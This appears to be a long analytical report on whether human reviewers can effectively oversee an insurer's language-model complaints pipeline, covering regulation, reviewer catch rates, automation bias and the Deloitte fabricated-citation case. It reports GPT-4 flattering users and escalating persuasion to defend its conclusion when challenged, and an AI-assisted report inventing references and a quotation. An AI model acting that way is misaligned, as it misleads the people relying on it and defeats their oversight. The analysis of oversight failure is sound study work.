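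The agency first writes a report on whether the algorithm is appropriate. Green argues that some uses, including facial recognition by police, should be off limits however accurate the algorithm is. For other uses, whether the algorithm is appropriate depends on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. If the agency wants people to oversee the algorithm, it must also produce evidence that they can. Green suggests experiments with members of the public, then with the staff who would do the job, followed by monitoring after launch.

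The public or an elected body then reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm without approval. Green bases this proposal on Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. A private insurer has no electorate, so its board or regulator would have to handle the review and approval.

The insurer could easily run the experiment with staff. It could take 500 old complaints, include 50 answers it knows to be wrong, and ask its handlers to review them at the pace managers plan to set. If the handlers caught 35 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 56% to 81%. That is imprecise, but enough to reject a business case that assumed 90%. The insurer should also have some handlers sort the same complaints without the model, to find out whether the pipeline improves on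 its previous process.

### Replies to Green

Much of Green's evidence comes from tools that predict future events, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a judge can't look up. People may do better when the right answer is in the file, as when a complaints handler checks the date a customer cancelled. This objection to Green's argument is weaker for omissions and ambiguous cases, where the file doesn't give a clear answer.

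Critics could also say that Green asks too much of agencies when he wants them to assume that oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. He cites research in which algorithms made more accurate predictions than public servants, so an agency that waits for proof may go on making worse decisions in the meantime. Green partly meets this objection by applying the requirement only to high-stakes uses. Where an algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, he would let it decide mostly or entirely alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the decisions worse. Sorting complaints into categories seems to be such a case. His argument could therefore lead the insurer to review fewer routine outputs and put more effort into justifying the pipeline.

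Another reply is that better design could make people better overseers. Green considers this an open question and mentions some promising methods, such as having reviewers record their own answer first, which Mitchell and colleagues also propose. But he points out that even perfect reviewers would not justify a system that violates people's rights, and that their success would make it harder to argue against using the system at all. This concern matters a great deal for facial recognition and much less for complaint sorting.

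The argument about blame seems to conflict with the professional rules in medicine and law, which deliberately make the signatory responsible, but the cases differ in what the signatory controls. The Colorado lawyer chose to use AI and not to check its output, while the complaints handler chose neither the pipeline nor the pace. Green wouldn't make operators immune, but would judge them by whether the system was fit for use and whether anyone could reasonably have done the checking they were given. That seems right, and it means that an insurer that wants handlers to take responsibility must let them slow down.

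### Who pays for the time

Managers can create a shortage of review time without intending to. *'Like drinking from a firehose'*, by Tate and Yang, information management researchers at Victoria University of Wellington, describes staff who use AI to produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, often on subjects they don't know well. An expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang say that the person who drafted a document used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. Some reviewers let things through because they can't keep up.

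Review can take up a larger share of the total time without taking more hours. If a report used to take 80 hours to write and 20 to review, and writing now takes five hours, the reviewer's share has risen from 20% to 80%, but she still spends 20 hours on each report. She becomes overloaded if the number of reports goes up or the drafts get worse. Tate and Yang describe both changes. Only a manager can limit the number of reports or hire more reviewers.

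They also say that, over time, overloaded experts burn out and leave, and the junior staff who replace them are more willing to trust AI-generated text and sign it off quickly. Meanwhile, companies are hiring fewer of the juniors who might have become experts. A senior manager at a large multinational told them of a goal to cut the company's engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

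The article's evidence is thin. It draws on an industry panel held for business students and on conversations with organisations, and it doesn't report how many people the researchers spoke to or how they chose them. Its 80% and 20% figures are rough impressions. The article usefully describes how overload can develop, but it can't show how common the problem is.

BCG, a consultancy, attributes the same shortage to incentives. Companies usually adopt generative AI to save time, and their designers set efficiency targets without allowing for the time a careful review takes. Managers then have to meet those targets, so reviewers worry about slowing work down. Disagreeing with the system is also harder than agreeing with it, because a reviewer may have to justify a rejection through tedious steps, and some organisations may require staff to accept the output.

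BCG mainly recommends including review time in the business case from the start. If the project no longer pays once that time is counted, the company can drop it before spending the money. BCG also wants reviewers to have a written procedure, a simple "report" button, and a summary of the evidence for and against each output.

It also suggests comparing how often reviewers reject outputs with the error rate found in testing. If tests lead a company to expect errors in 20% of outputs and reviewers flag only 5%, the review probably isn't working. A large gap like that is a good warning sign, but a small one is little evidence that the review works. In the earlier example of full review, reviewers changed 3.4% of the outputs, close to the pipeline's 4% error rate, yet they missed 160 errors. The two rates were close because reviewers also changed some correct outputs, which offset most of the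 missed errors in the count.

BCG sells advice on how to organise AI projects, so it has an interest in concluding that oversight needs careful design. It gives no data on how often these incentives weaken review. Still, its account of targets fits what the EDPS reports about Robodebt, where the damage came from a directive to process notices quickly.

### What managers have to settle

An analyst can measure that the pipeline gets 4% of complaints wrong, but she cannot determine by testing whether 4% is acceptable. That depends on how the insurer weighs its customers' losses against its own costs, and she has no authority to decide that for the insurer. The table shows six such decisions, with answers the insurer might write down.

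| Decision | A possible answer | Why test results don't settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Sort complaints and mark possible refunds, but never refuse a claim | Customers may be entitled to a person's decision even if the model is accurate |
| Tolerable error | At most 250 wrong answers a month after review, including at most 50 missed refunds | Fewer errors mean more review, and somebody has to pay for it |
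| Who signs | The complaints director for the pipeline, and handlers only for cases they had time to check fully | Responsibility should follow the power to change things |
| What the software logs | The complaint, the answer, the versions of the prompt and model, the reviewer, and any correction with its reason | Fuller logs make errors easier to trace but hold more personal data |
| Who hears of a failure | The analyst the same day, the director if it affects more than 20 customers, and every customer who lost money | The insurer may prefer to keep quiet |
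| Who may stop the pipeline | Any team leader, at once, though only the director may restart it | Stopping it sends a day's complaints back to staff |

Under the last answer, stopping is deliberately easier than restarting, because a mistaken stop costs the insurer some overtime, while a team leader who has to find a director on a Friday evening before stopping may let hundreds of wrong answers go out.

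Somebody also has to check that managers keep to these decisions. The EU's voluntary code for companies that build general-purpose AI models offers a possible template, although it does not apply to the insurer. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) says the code separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At the insurer, the board could oversee the risk and the complaints director could own it. Compliance staff could support and monitor the director, and internal auditors could check independently that the arrangement works. The code also requires companies to give the people with these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power.

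### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's two main articles on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. The insurer's complaint sorter is probably not high-risk, because the Act's entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies, but the insurer should still record its reasoning. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, warns that most teams have opinions about whether a system is high-risk but few have an approved written decision.

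According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (the companies that develop a system) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to stop the system.

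The duties of deployers, the organisations that use a system, are in the European Commission's *Article 26*. They must:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights;
- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, as far as they control them;
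- tell staff before using it in the workplace, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

An insurer that builds its own high-risk system on someone else's model would probably be both provider and deployer. If EU financial law regulates the insurer's internal governance, complying with those governance rules satisfies the general duty to monitor.

All these duties fall on organisations, and in practice on their managers. Neither article places a legal duty on the individual reviewer. Article 14 describes what she must be able to do, and her employer has to make sure she can do it.

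The articles don't set a minimum time for each case or a minimum catch rate, and Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. "Necessary support" should surely include enough time, but the text doesn't mention time. The IAPP finds that companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight, but a chart doesn't show whether a handler has two minutes for each complaint or ten. Green's criticism that no policy required agencies to test oversight in advance still partly applies, because Article 14 requires a system that people can oversee effectively but doesn't require an experiment to find out whether they do.

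These rules are also not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was a lack of technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, notes that the standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had published only one of the standards by October 2026.

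Systems already in use by the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. It isn't clear whether a new prompt would count as a significant change, though replacing the model seems more likely to. The omnibus also softened a training duty that covers all AI systems. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, and now they have to take measures to support its development.

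### What the UK regulator expects

According to the law firm Wiggin's *Automated decision-making*, the UK data protection rules on automated decisions apply when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and there is no meaningful human involvement. An organisation therefore can't avoid the rules by having someone approve outputs without considering them. This answers one of Green's criticisms, that bans on "solely" automated decisions encourage rubber-stamping.

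The current version of these rules took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). The regulator (the ICO) describes the change as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance*. More organisations can now automate significant decisions, but they must let people contest them.

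The ICO's detailed guidance on automated decisions is still a draft. The regulator opened a consultation on *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) on 31 March 2026, and its report *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November. A statutory code will follow, and the ICO asked companies that work with AI agents to submit evidence for it by 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*).

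Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* gives employers two conditions for meaningful human involvement. A person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority to change the outcome. Managers have to arrange both, along with safeguards for decisions that remain automated. The reviewer has to consider the case and not just approve it. If she doesn't, the organisation may be making automated decisions without knowing it, and would itself be breaking the law.

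Ineffective human oversight may be common. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations on the use of automated decision-making* reports that the ICO spoke to more than 30 employers about recruitment tools and found that they often relied on the tools alone, without effective human oversight. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also refers to evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

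Most of the insurer's outputs probably fall outside these rules, since sending a complaint to the wrong team rarely has a significant effect on anyone. The rules could well apply to an automatic refusal of a large claim.

### American guidance

Under NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, executive leaders are responsible for decisions about AI risk. NIST also asks organisations to define who does what in human oversight, document how the oversight works, and assign responsibility for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways. These are all jobs for managers. The people who operate and monitor the system carry out the procedures managers define, and NIST sets no target for how many errors they should catch.

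American bank supervisors have dealt with a similar problem for longer, because banks rely on statistical models to price loans and estimate losses. In 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency called for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by informed people independent enough to find a model's faults. They said this depends on incentives, competence and influence. The board and senior managers had to set up the system of checks and give the checkers enough standing, and the checkers had to test the models and report any weaknesses.

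The bank regulators replaced this guidance in April 2026, and the new version does not cover generative AI. A bank with a pipeline like the insurer's therefore has to rely on its general duty to manage risk. The older guidance still describes well what the complaints handler lacks. She may be competent, but her incentives favour speed and she has no influence over whether the insurer keeps the pipeline.

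### Deloitte's report for the Australian government

Australia's employment department paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review a computer system that helps penalise welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations, such as looking for work. The department published the report in July 2025. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, then noticed that it cited nonexistent works. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment about Robodebt.

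False references are among the easiest errors to catch, since a reviewer only has to look for the cited work. It is therefore more likely that nobody had the job of opening every reference, or that whoever had it lacked the time, than that the limits of human attention were to blame. Deloitte did not publicly explain which. The department did not catch the errors before publication either.

Deloitte answered for the mistakes as a firm by agreeing to repay the final instalment of its fee. This doesn't fit Green's prediction that the person who did the checking will be blamed, perhaps because the department had a contract with the firm and could ask for money back. A customer who misses out on a £46 refund has much less leverage over her insurer.

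The department published a corrected version in October 2025, without the invented quotation and the false references. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a tool licensed by the department and based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed, so it is unclear how much the recommendations had relied on those references.

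## How many errors reviewers catch

Full and selective review both rely on a reviewer noticing errors in the answers she sees. Her overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well she does this. At the insurer, where 96% of answers are right, a reviewer who accepted everything unread would make the correct decision 96% of the time and catch no errors.

### Two measures of a reviewer

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose studying oversight with signal detection theory, which psychologists use for judgements made on uncertain evidence. The theory separates a reviewer's sensitivity (how well she tells wrong answers from right ones) from her response bias (how readily she reports an error on given evidence). According to OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, simple accuracy figures often do not separate the two.

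The theory assumes that every answer gives the reviewer an impression of how wrong it looks. Wrong answers tend to look worse than right ones, but the two groups overlap, and she rejects any answer that looks worse than some cut-off. If the impressions in each group follow a bell curve of the same width, the distance between the curves measures her sensitivity:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the catch rate and F is the false alarm rate. The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 60% becomes 0.25 and 5% becomes −1.64. A reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers has a d′ of 0.25 − (−1.64), or about 1.9. A reviewer who guessed at random would have a d′ of 0.

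Her cut-off is at −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is 0.7. A positive number means that she leans towards acceptance.

The next table shows three reviewers who each check 1,000 outputs containing 40 errors. All three have a d′ of 1.9, so they are equally good at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. They differ only in how readily they reject an output.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers left |
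|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans strongly towards acceptance | 25% | 0.5% | 10 | 5 | 35 |
| Leans towards acceptance | 60% | 5% | 24 | 48 | 64 |
| Leans slightly towards rejection | 85% | 20% | 34 | 192 | 198 |

Of the three reviewers, only the first improves the results, although her catch rate makes her look careless. A manager who looked only at catch rates would prefer the third, who leaves almost five times as many wrong answers as she started with.

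Working conditions can affect both measures. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists badly designed screens, too little time, and lack of attention, motivation or training among the reasons people miss signs of a problem. These would lower a reviewer's sensitivity. Having to fill in a tedious form for every rejection would mainly make her more likely to accept outputs, and a better screen wouldn't change that.

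Calculating either rate also requires agreement on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues make this point about unfair outputs, which nobody can count without first choosing a standard of fairness. The same problem arises with the customer who cancelled by telephone. Until the insurer has a rule for such cases, nobody can tell whether a reviewer who changes the answer has corrected it.

### When review does more harm than good

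The second reviewer in the table fixes 24 of the 40 errors but spoils 48 of the 960 right answers. She judges 95% of the right answers correctly, but there are so many of them that she still spoils more answers than she fixes.

Suppose a share p of N outputs is wrong. A reviewer fixes N·p·H of them and spoils N·(1 − p)·F of the others. Review reduces the number of wrong answers only if the first figure is larger, which means that

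F < H·p / (1 − p).

With p at 4% and H at 60%, the limit on the false alarm rate is 0.6 × 0.04 / 0.96, or 2.5%. The earlier example of full review assumed a rate of 1%, which is below this limit, and left 256 wrong answers out of 10,000. At 5%, the same reviewers would leave 640 wrong answers, and the insurer would do better to use the model's answers without review, which contain 400 errors.

The condition assumes that the insurer changes every answer a reviewer rejects, without a second check. In the example, the reviewer rejects 72 answers, 48 of which are right. If a colleague reread all 72, restored 40 of the right answers and mistakenly restored two of the errors, only 26 wrong answers would be left, a large improvement for 72 extra readings.

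It also assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad. If missing an error harms the insurer's customers five times as much as changing a right answer to a wrong one, the limit rises fivefold to 12.5%. A false alarm in a drafted letter may do no harm, since a reviewer can replace one good sentence with another.

Doctors have the same problem with tests for rare conditions. *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, describes an approved program that detects 94% of blood clots in the lungs and wrongly flags 5% of scans without one. When 3% of scans show a clot, 63% of the program's alarms are false.

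### Doctors checking drafted replies

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested doctors on a task much like checking the insurer's drafted letters. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes them as a misspelt drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

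Each error got past at least 13 of the 20 doctors. On average, a doctor missed about two-thirds of the four faulty drafts. Only one doctor corrected all four, and five noticed the problem in the reply about the child.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft but left the error in. An insurer that treats edits as proof of checking could therefore be wrong. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% considered them safe to use.

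With only 80 decisions by doctors about faulty drafts, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 23% to 44%, even if those decisions were independent of one another. Testing only four errors adds more uncertainty. No real patient was at risk, which may have made the doctors less careful. They also all worked from drafts, so the results don't show how many would have overlooked the blood clot when writing a reply themselves. The catch rate also doesn't show whether the doctors failed to see the errors or saw something odd and let it pass.

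Doctors seem less willing to accept drafts in live use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that use was also low in other live pilots and that drafts almost always needed editing before they were sent.

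But clinicians can ignore a draft without finding the error in it. The New York system produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply, and clinicians may have set aside many of the others because of their style or length. These figures are a reason not to assume that reviewers always lean towards acceptance, but they don't contradict the low catch rate in the simulation.

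### Automation bias

A common explanation for missed errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Low catch rates don't prove this bias, because people also miss errors in work that involved no machine. A better test compares how the same people perform with right and wrong suggestions.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

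When the suggestions were right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. The insurer could therefore expect its senior handlers to accept fewer wrong answers than its new handlers, but still to accept some.

The correct suggestions probably helped the radiologists, so the drop is larger than the harm from a wrong suggestion compared with no suggestion. The product was also imaginary, and a real one that was wrong in 30% of cases might soon lose its users' trust.

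Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested whether people defer to AI more than they would to a colleague. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers an exercise already marked 5 out of 10, with a checklist stating which of the student's five answers were correct. In one version four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh, while in the other only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers attributed the mark at random to either a colleague or an AI system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

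When the given mark of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI system had. The raw difference is 0.20 points, or 14%. Adjusting for the teachers' characteristics and location raises the estimate to 0.30 points, which gives the headline result that the gap was 22% larger for AI.

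When the mark was too lenient, the average gap was 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for AI, a difference that is not statistically significant. But the confidence interval is wide, from 0.63 points in the AI system's favour to 0.41 points against it, so it doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

The gaps under the colleague label are more worrying for the insurer than the difference between the labels. A teacher who left the 5 in place would have been three points off. On average, the teachers removed only about half of that error from the harsh marks and about a third from the lenient ones, even though the correct answers were ticked in front of them. People seem to stay close to a mark already on the page, whoever gave it, and the AI label made this somewhat worse in one of the two cases.

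Some of the gap may reflect honest disagreement about the fair mark rather than missed errors. A teacher might give credit for effort, or consider one of the five answers more important than the others. Goulas and colleagues found the same effect of the AI label when they moved the fair mark up and down by a point, but this doesn't establish how much of the 1.39-point gap came from such disagreement.

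The researchers suggest that teachers took strictness as a sign of competence, but this is less convincing than the main result. They asked about the grader's ability only after the teachers had given their marks. The teachers also rated the AI system's ability below the colleague's in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with greater trust in the system.

Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* highlights another finding, that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. Goulas and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between some of these groups could be due to chance, so an insurer shouldn't choose its reviewers by age, education or confidence with technology.

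Every mark in the experiment was wrong, so the experiment can't measure how often teachers flag correct marks as errors. The fair mark was also much easier to work out than it would be in a real classroom. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and tiredness could make teachers rely more on AI or use more independent judgement.

### Asking the model to justify itself

A reviewer who doubts an answer might ask the model to explain it. Randazzo and colleagues studied what happened when BCG consultants did this with GPT-4 while analysing a fictitious company's clothing brands to recommend one for investment. Walsh reports in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* that the model's replies became more insistent as the consultants pushed back. The model first added statistics to support its original conclusion. If a consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them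 and promised to be more open, but kept the conclusion. It then used a wider mix of appeals to its credibility, logic and its rapport with the user.

Accounts of the study give two sample sizes. Walsh refers to 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's output, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, refers to 244 consultants. Probably 244 took part and 72 of them challenged the model. The total of 4,339 prompts fits this explanation, because it averages about 18 per person for 244 people but 60 for 72. If so, about 70% of the consultants never challenged the model, which could be a bigger problem for oversight than the model's persuasion.

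Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the task may not have had a correct answer, and that a business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor. The criticism is fair, because without an agreed answer it's hard to say whether a consultant who gave in had made a mistake. The researchers classified the model's tactics rather than counting how many wrong answers people accepted.

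The experiment used GPT-4, which dates from 2023, so it can't show whether current models concede more readily or argue more persuasively. Hila Lifshitz, one of the researchers, concludes that "the entire human-in-the-loop architecture is compromised". This goes too far for a pipeline like the insurer's, where the complaints handler sees a category or a letter on a form and doesn't debate with the model. But the study gives the handler a good reason to settle doubts by opening the policy record instead of asking the model whether it is sure.

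### Where review has worked

The most impressive figures in favour of human review come from medical dictation. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) reports that review reduced the share of speech-recognition notes with at least one clinically significant error from 63.6% to 7.8%. An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly affect a patient's later care. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) repeats these figures as a reduction in clinically significant errors, but the percentages refer to notes.

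Zhou and colleagues examined 217 notes that 144 doctors at two American health organisations dictated in 2016. Software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the doctor reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording.

| Version | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
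|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the doctor signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

Transcriptionists reduced the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and the doctors then reduced the remainder by about half. These are net figures, because either group could also have added errors. The doctors reduced errors of all kinds by only 29%, so they seem to have paid more attention to the serious ones.

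The transcriptionists had several advantages over the doctors. Correcting text was their job, they could listen to the recording, and many of the software's mistakes were obvious nonsense, such as "layman will try therapy" for treatment with the drug lamotrigine. The doctors received cleaner text and had other work to do. Sixteen signed notes still contained the marks that transcriptionists insert when they can't make out a word, so some doctors probably signed without reading. In three of those notes, the missing word was clinically significant.

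The insurer's complaints handler is more like the doctors than the transcriptionists, because language models rarely write nonsense and she checks outputs alongside her usual work. To get results like the transcriptionists', the insurer would have to give reviewers similar conditions, with checking as their main job and the source open beside the output.

The study also shows that errors are hard to count. In a subset of 33 notes, two people independently marked the errors, and each missed about 22% of those the other had found. Most of the errors that only one of them found were minor changes to ordinary words, so the count of serious errors is probably more reliable than the total. All the notes came from one company's software.

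People can also find problems that automatic tests miss. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) examines silent failures, which set off no alarm, in a working system built on language models. The system's 4,286 tests and 827 other automatic checks all passed during most of the incidents. The most productive way to find the failures was for a person to look at the product as a user would.

The paper acknowledges that it collected only failures the tests had missed, which makes the tests look worse than they were. It also counts only failures that somebody eventually discovered, so it can't provide a catch rate. Still, it is good evidence that people notice problems nobody thought to test for. A model that reviewed the previous day's outputs also found real faults, including an invented statement and two bugs in itself.

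### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer can catch many errors and still do worse than the model alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments, with over 300 measured effects. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The difference was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07) in Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the spread of individual results.

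This comparison is demanding, because people who improve a great deal with AI's help still count as a failure if the AI would have done better alone. But it is the right comparison for the insurer, because the insurer could use the model's answers without review.

The average also covers two opposite effects. Combining people with the AI improved results where people were better than the AI, and made results worse where the AI was better. This fits the condition for review to help, since people who are less accurate than the model will tend to overrule it when it is right. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that organisations often introduce a system to overcome people's shortcomings and then ask those same people to oversee it.

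*AutoAnalysis* (2026) keeps this analysis up to date using AI agents that search for new experiments and extract the results with little human involvement. Among experiments that also tested the AI alone, it estimates the disadvantage of combinations at −0.35, with an interval from −0.52 to −0.18. The loss is larger than in the 2024 analysis, but the intervals overlap, so it is too early to say that combinations are getting worse. The later evidence does make it less likely that the original result was due to chance.

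Both analyses cover many kinds of experiments, and few are likely to resemble a complaints department, so the insurer can't use them to determine whether its own reviewers help. But the results do undermine the assumption that adding a person can only make a system safer.

Average accuracy may also be the wrong thing to compare. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader adds safety only if the clinician and the model make mistakes on different cases. Suppose the insurer's handlers, working without the model, would get 8% of complaints wrong, compared with the model's 4%. If their mistakes were unrelated to the model's, they would still know the right answer to 368 of the 400 complaints it gets wrong. But if both struggle with long emails and complicated policies, the handlers might know the right answer to only 200, and even perfect attention wouldn't help them with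 the rest.

If some handlers sort old complaints without the model, as suggested earlier, the insurer can see how many of the complaints the model got wrong they sort correctly. Comparing that figure with the number of errors they catch during review would show how many they miss through haste or deference to the model.

### Rare errors and stronger models

Model errors were much more common in these experiments than in a good pipeline. Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts (22%) were faulty. The radiologists received wrong suggestions for 30% of the later mammograms, and every mark that the Greek teachers saw was wrong. The insurer's model is wrong 4% of the time, and a stronger one might be wrong only 1%.

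People generally become worse at detecting a signal as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), a paper about how language models react to rare faults, describes this as well documented in human observers. Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their doctors, who may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, but they didn't test this by comparing groups with different numbers of faulty drafts.

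A reviewer's catch rate can fall even if she is still paying attention. If she wants as few wrong answers as possible to go out, she should demand stronger evidence before rejecting an answer when errors are rare. Under signal detection theory, the best rule is to reject an answer only if its appearance is at least (1 − p)/p times as likely for a wrong answer as for a right one, where p is the error rate. That ratio is 24 at an error rate of 4% and 99 at 1%.

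The next table applies this to a reviewer whose d′ stays at 1.9.

| Errors in 1,000 outputs | Wrong answers left if she catches 60% and falsely rejects 5% | Her catch rate at the best cut-off | Wrong answers left at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222, as in the doctors' drafts | 128 | 61% | 128 |
| 40, as at the insurer | 64 | 23% | 35 |
| 10, with a stronger model | 54 | 7% | 10 |

When 22% of answers are wrong, the reviewer's usual habits are almost ideal. If only 1% were wrong, the same habits would increase the number of wrong answers fivefold. She would do best to accept nearly everything, but then her review would achieve almost nothing. Even a reviewer much better at telling right answers from wrong ones (a d′ of 3) would leave about six in every ten errors uncorrected.

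These figures apply to a reviewer who judges by appearances. A reviewer who opens the policy record and finds a cancellation date of 18 March, when the letter gives 28 March, has near-certain evidence of an error and will hardly ever raise a false alarm. Her review can help however rare such errors are, as long as the insurer pays for the time. The table is more relevant to omissions, ambiguous complaints and two-minute checks. It also gives all errors equal weight, but an insurer that considers missed refunds much worse than false alarms would want her to reject more letters.

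A stronger model may also leave errors that are harder to spot, and the medical notes provide some indirect evidence of this. Transcriptionists reduced clinically significant errors from about one in 235 words to one in 2,700, and the doctors who read the cleaner text removed only half of what was left. The share of errors that involved clinical information had risen from 16% to 27%. But the doctors differed from the transcriptionists in training, time and motivation, so rarity is only one possible reason for their lower catch rate. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes people more likely to accept errors, but notes that the studies it covers did not test this directly.

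A model's accuracy also doesn't determine how much review it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. That target is far below what the insurer already achieves, but the result suggests that the insurer should look at where a new model makes its mistakes before reducing the number of reviewers.

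Rare errors make audits less reliable too. An auditor who misses errors underestimates how many remain, but one who also rejects some right answers can overestimate the number. In the example of selective review, an auditor who checked all 9,000 unreviewed complaints, caught 70% of the 160 errors and wrongly rejected 1% of the right answers would report 112 real errors and 88 false ones, a total of 200. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about language models that label posts. When violations are rare, false positives distort the measured rate more than misses do. An insurer that knows its auditor's two rates can correct the estimate:

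true error rate = (measured error rate − F) / (H − F).

Measuring those rates is difficult when errors are rare. At an error rate of 1%, a reviewer would have to read 5,000 ordinary outputs to encounter 50 errors. The staff experiment suggested earlier is quicker because it puts 50 known errors among 500 old complaints. But handlers who see an error in one complaint out of ten may be more alert, or reject more readily, than in an ordinary week. A catch rate of 70% in that test is therefore probably higher than the rate in live work. The insurer could get a more realistic figure by mixing the same 50 errors into several thousand complaints over a month, but this would take much longer.

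## Whether better-organised review catches more

If the insurer's handlers catch too few errors, managers can reorganise the review before giving up on it. Researchers and consultants have suggested having reviewers answer before they see the model's output, making corrections easy, showing the source beside the output, planting known errors, limiting workload, paying for accuracy and choosing reviewers more carefully. Few experiments have tested these measures on people doing their ordinary jobs, and several of the best found no benefit.

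### How suggestions change people's answers

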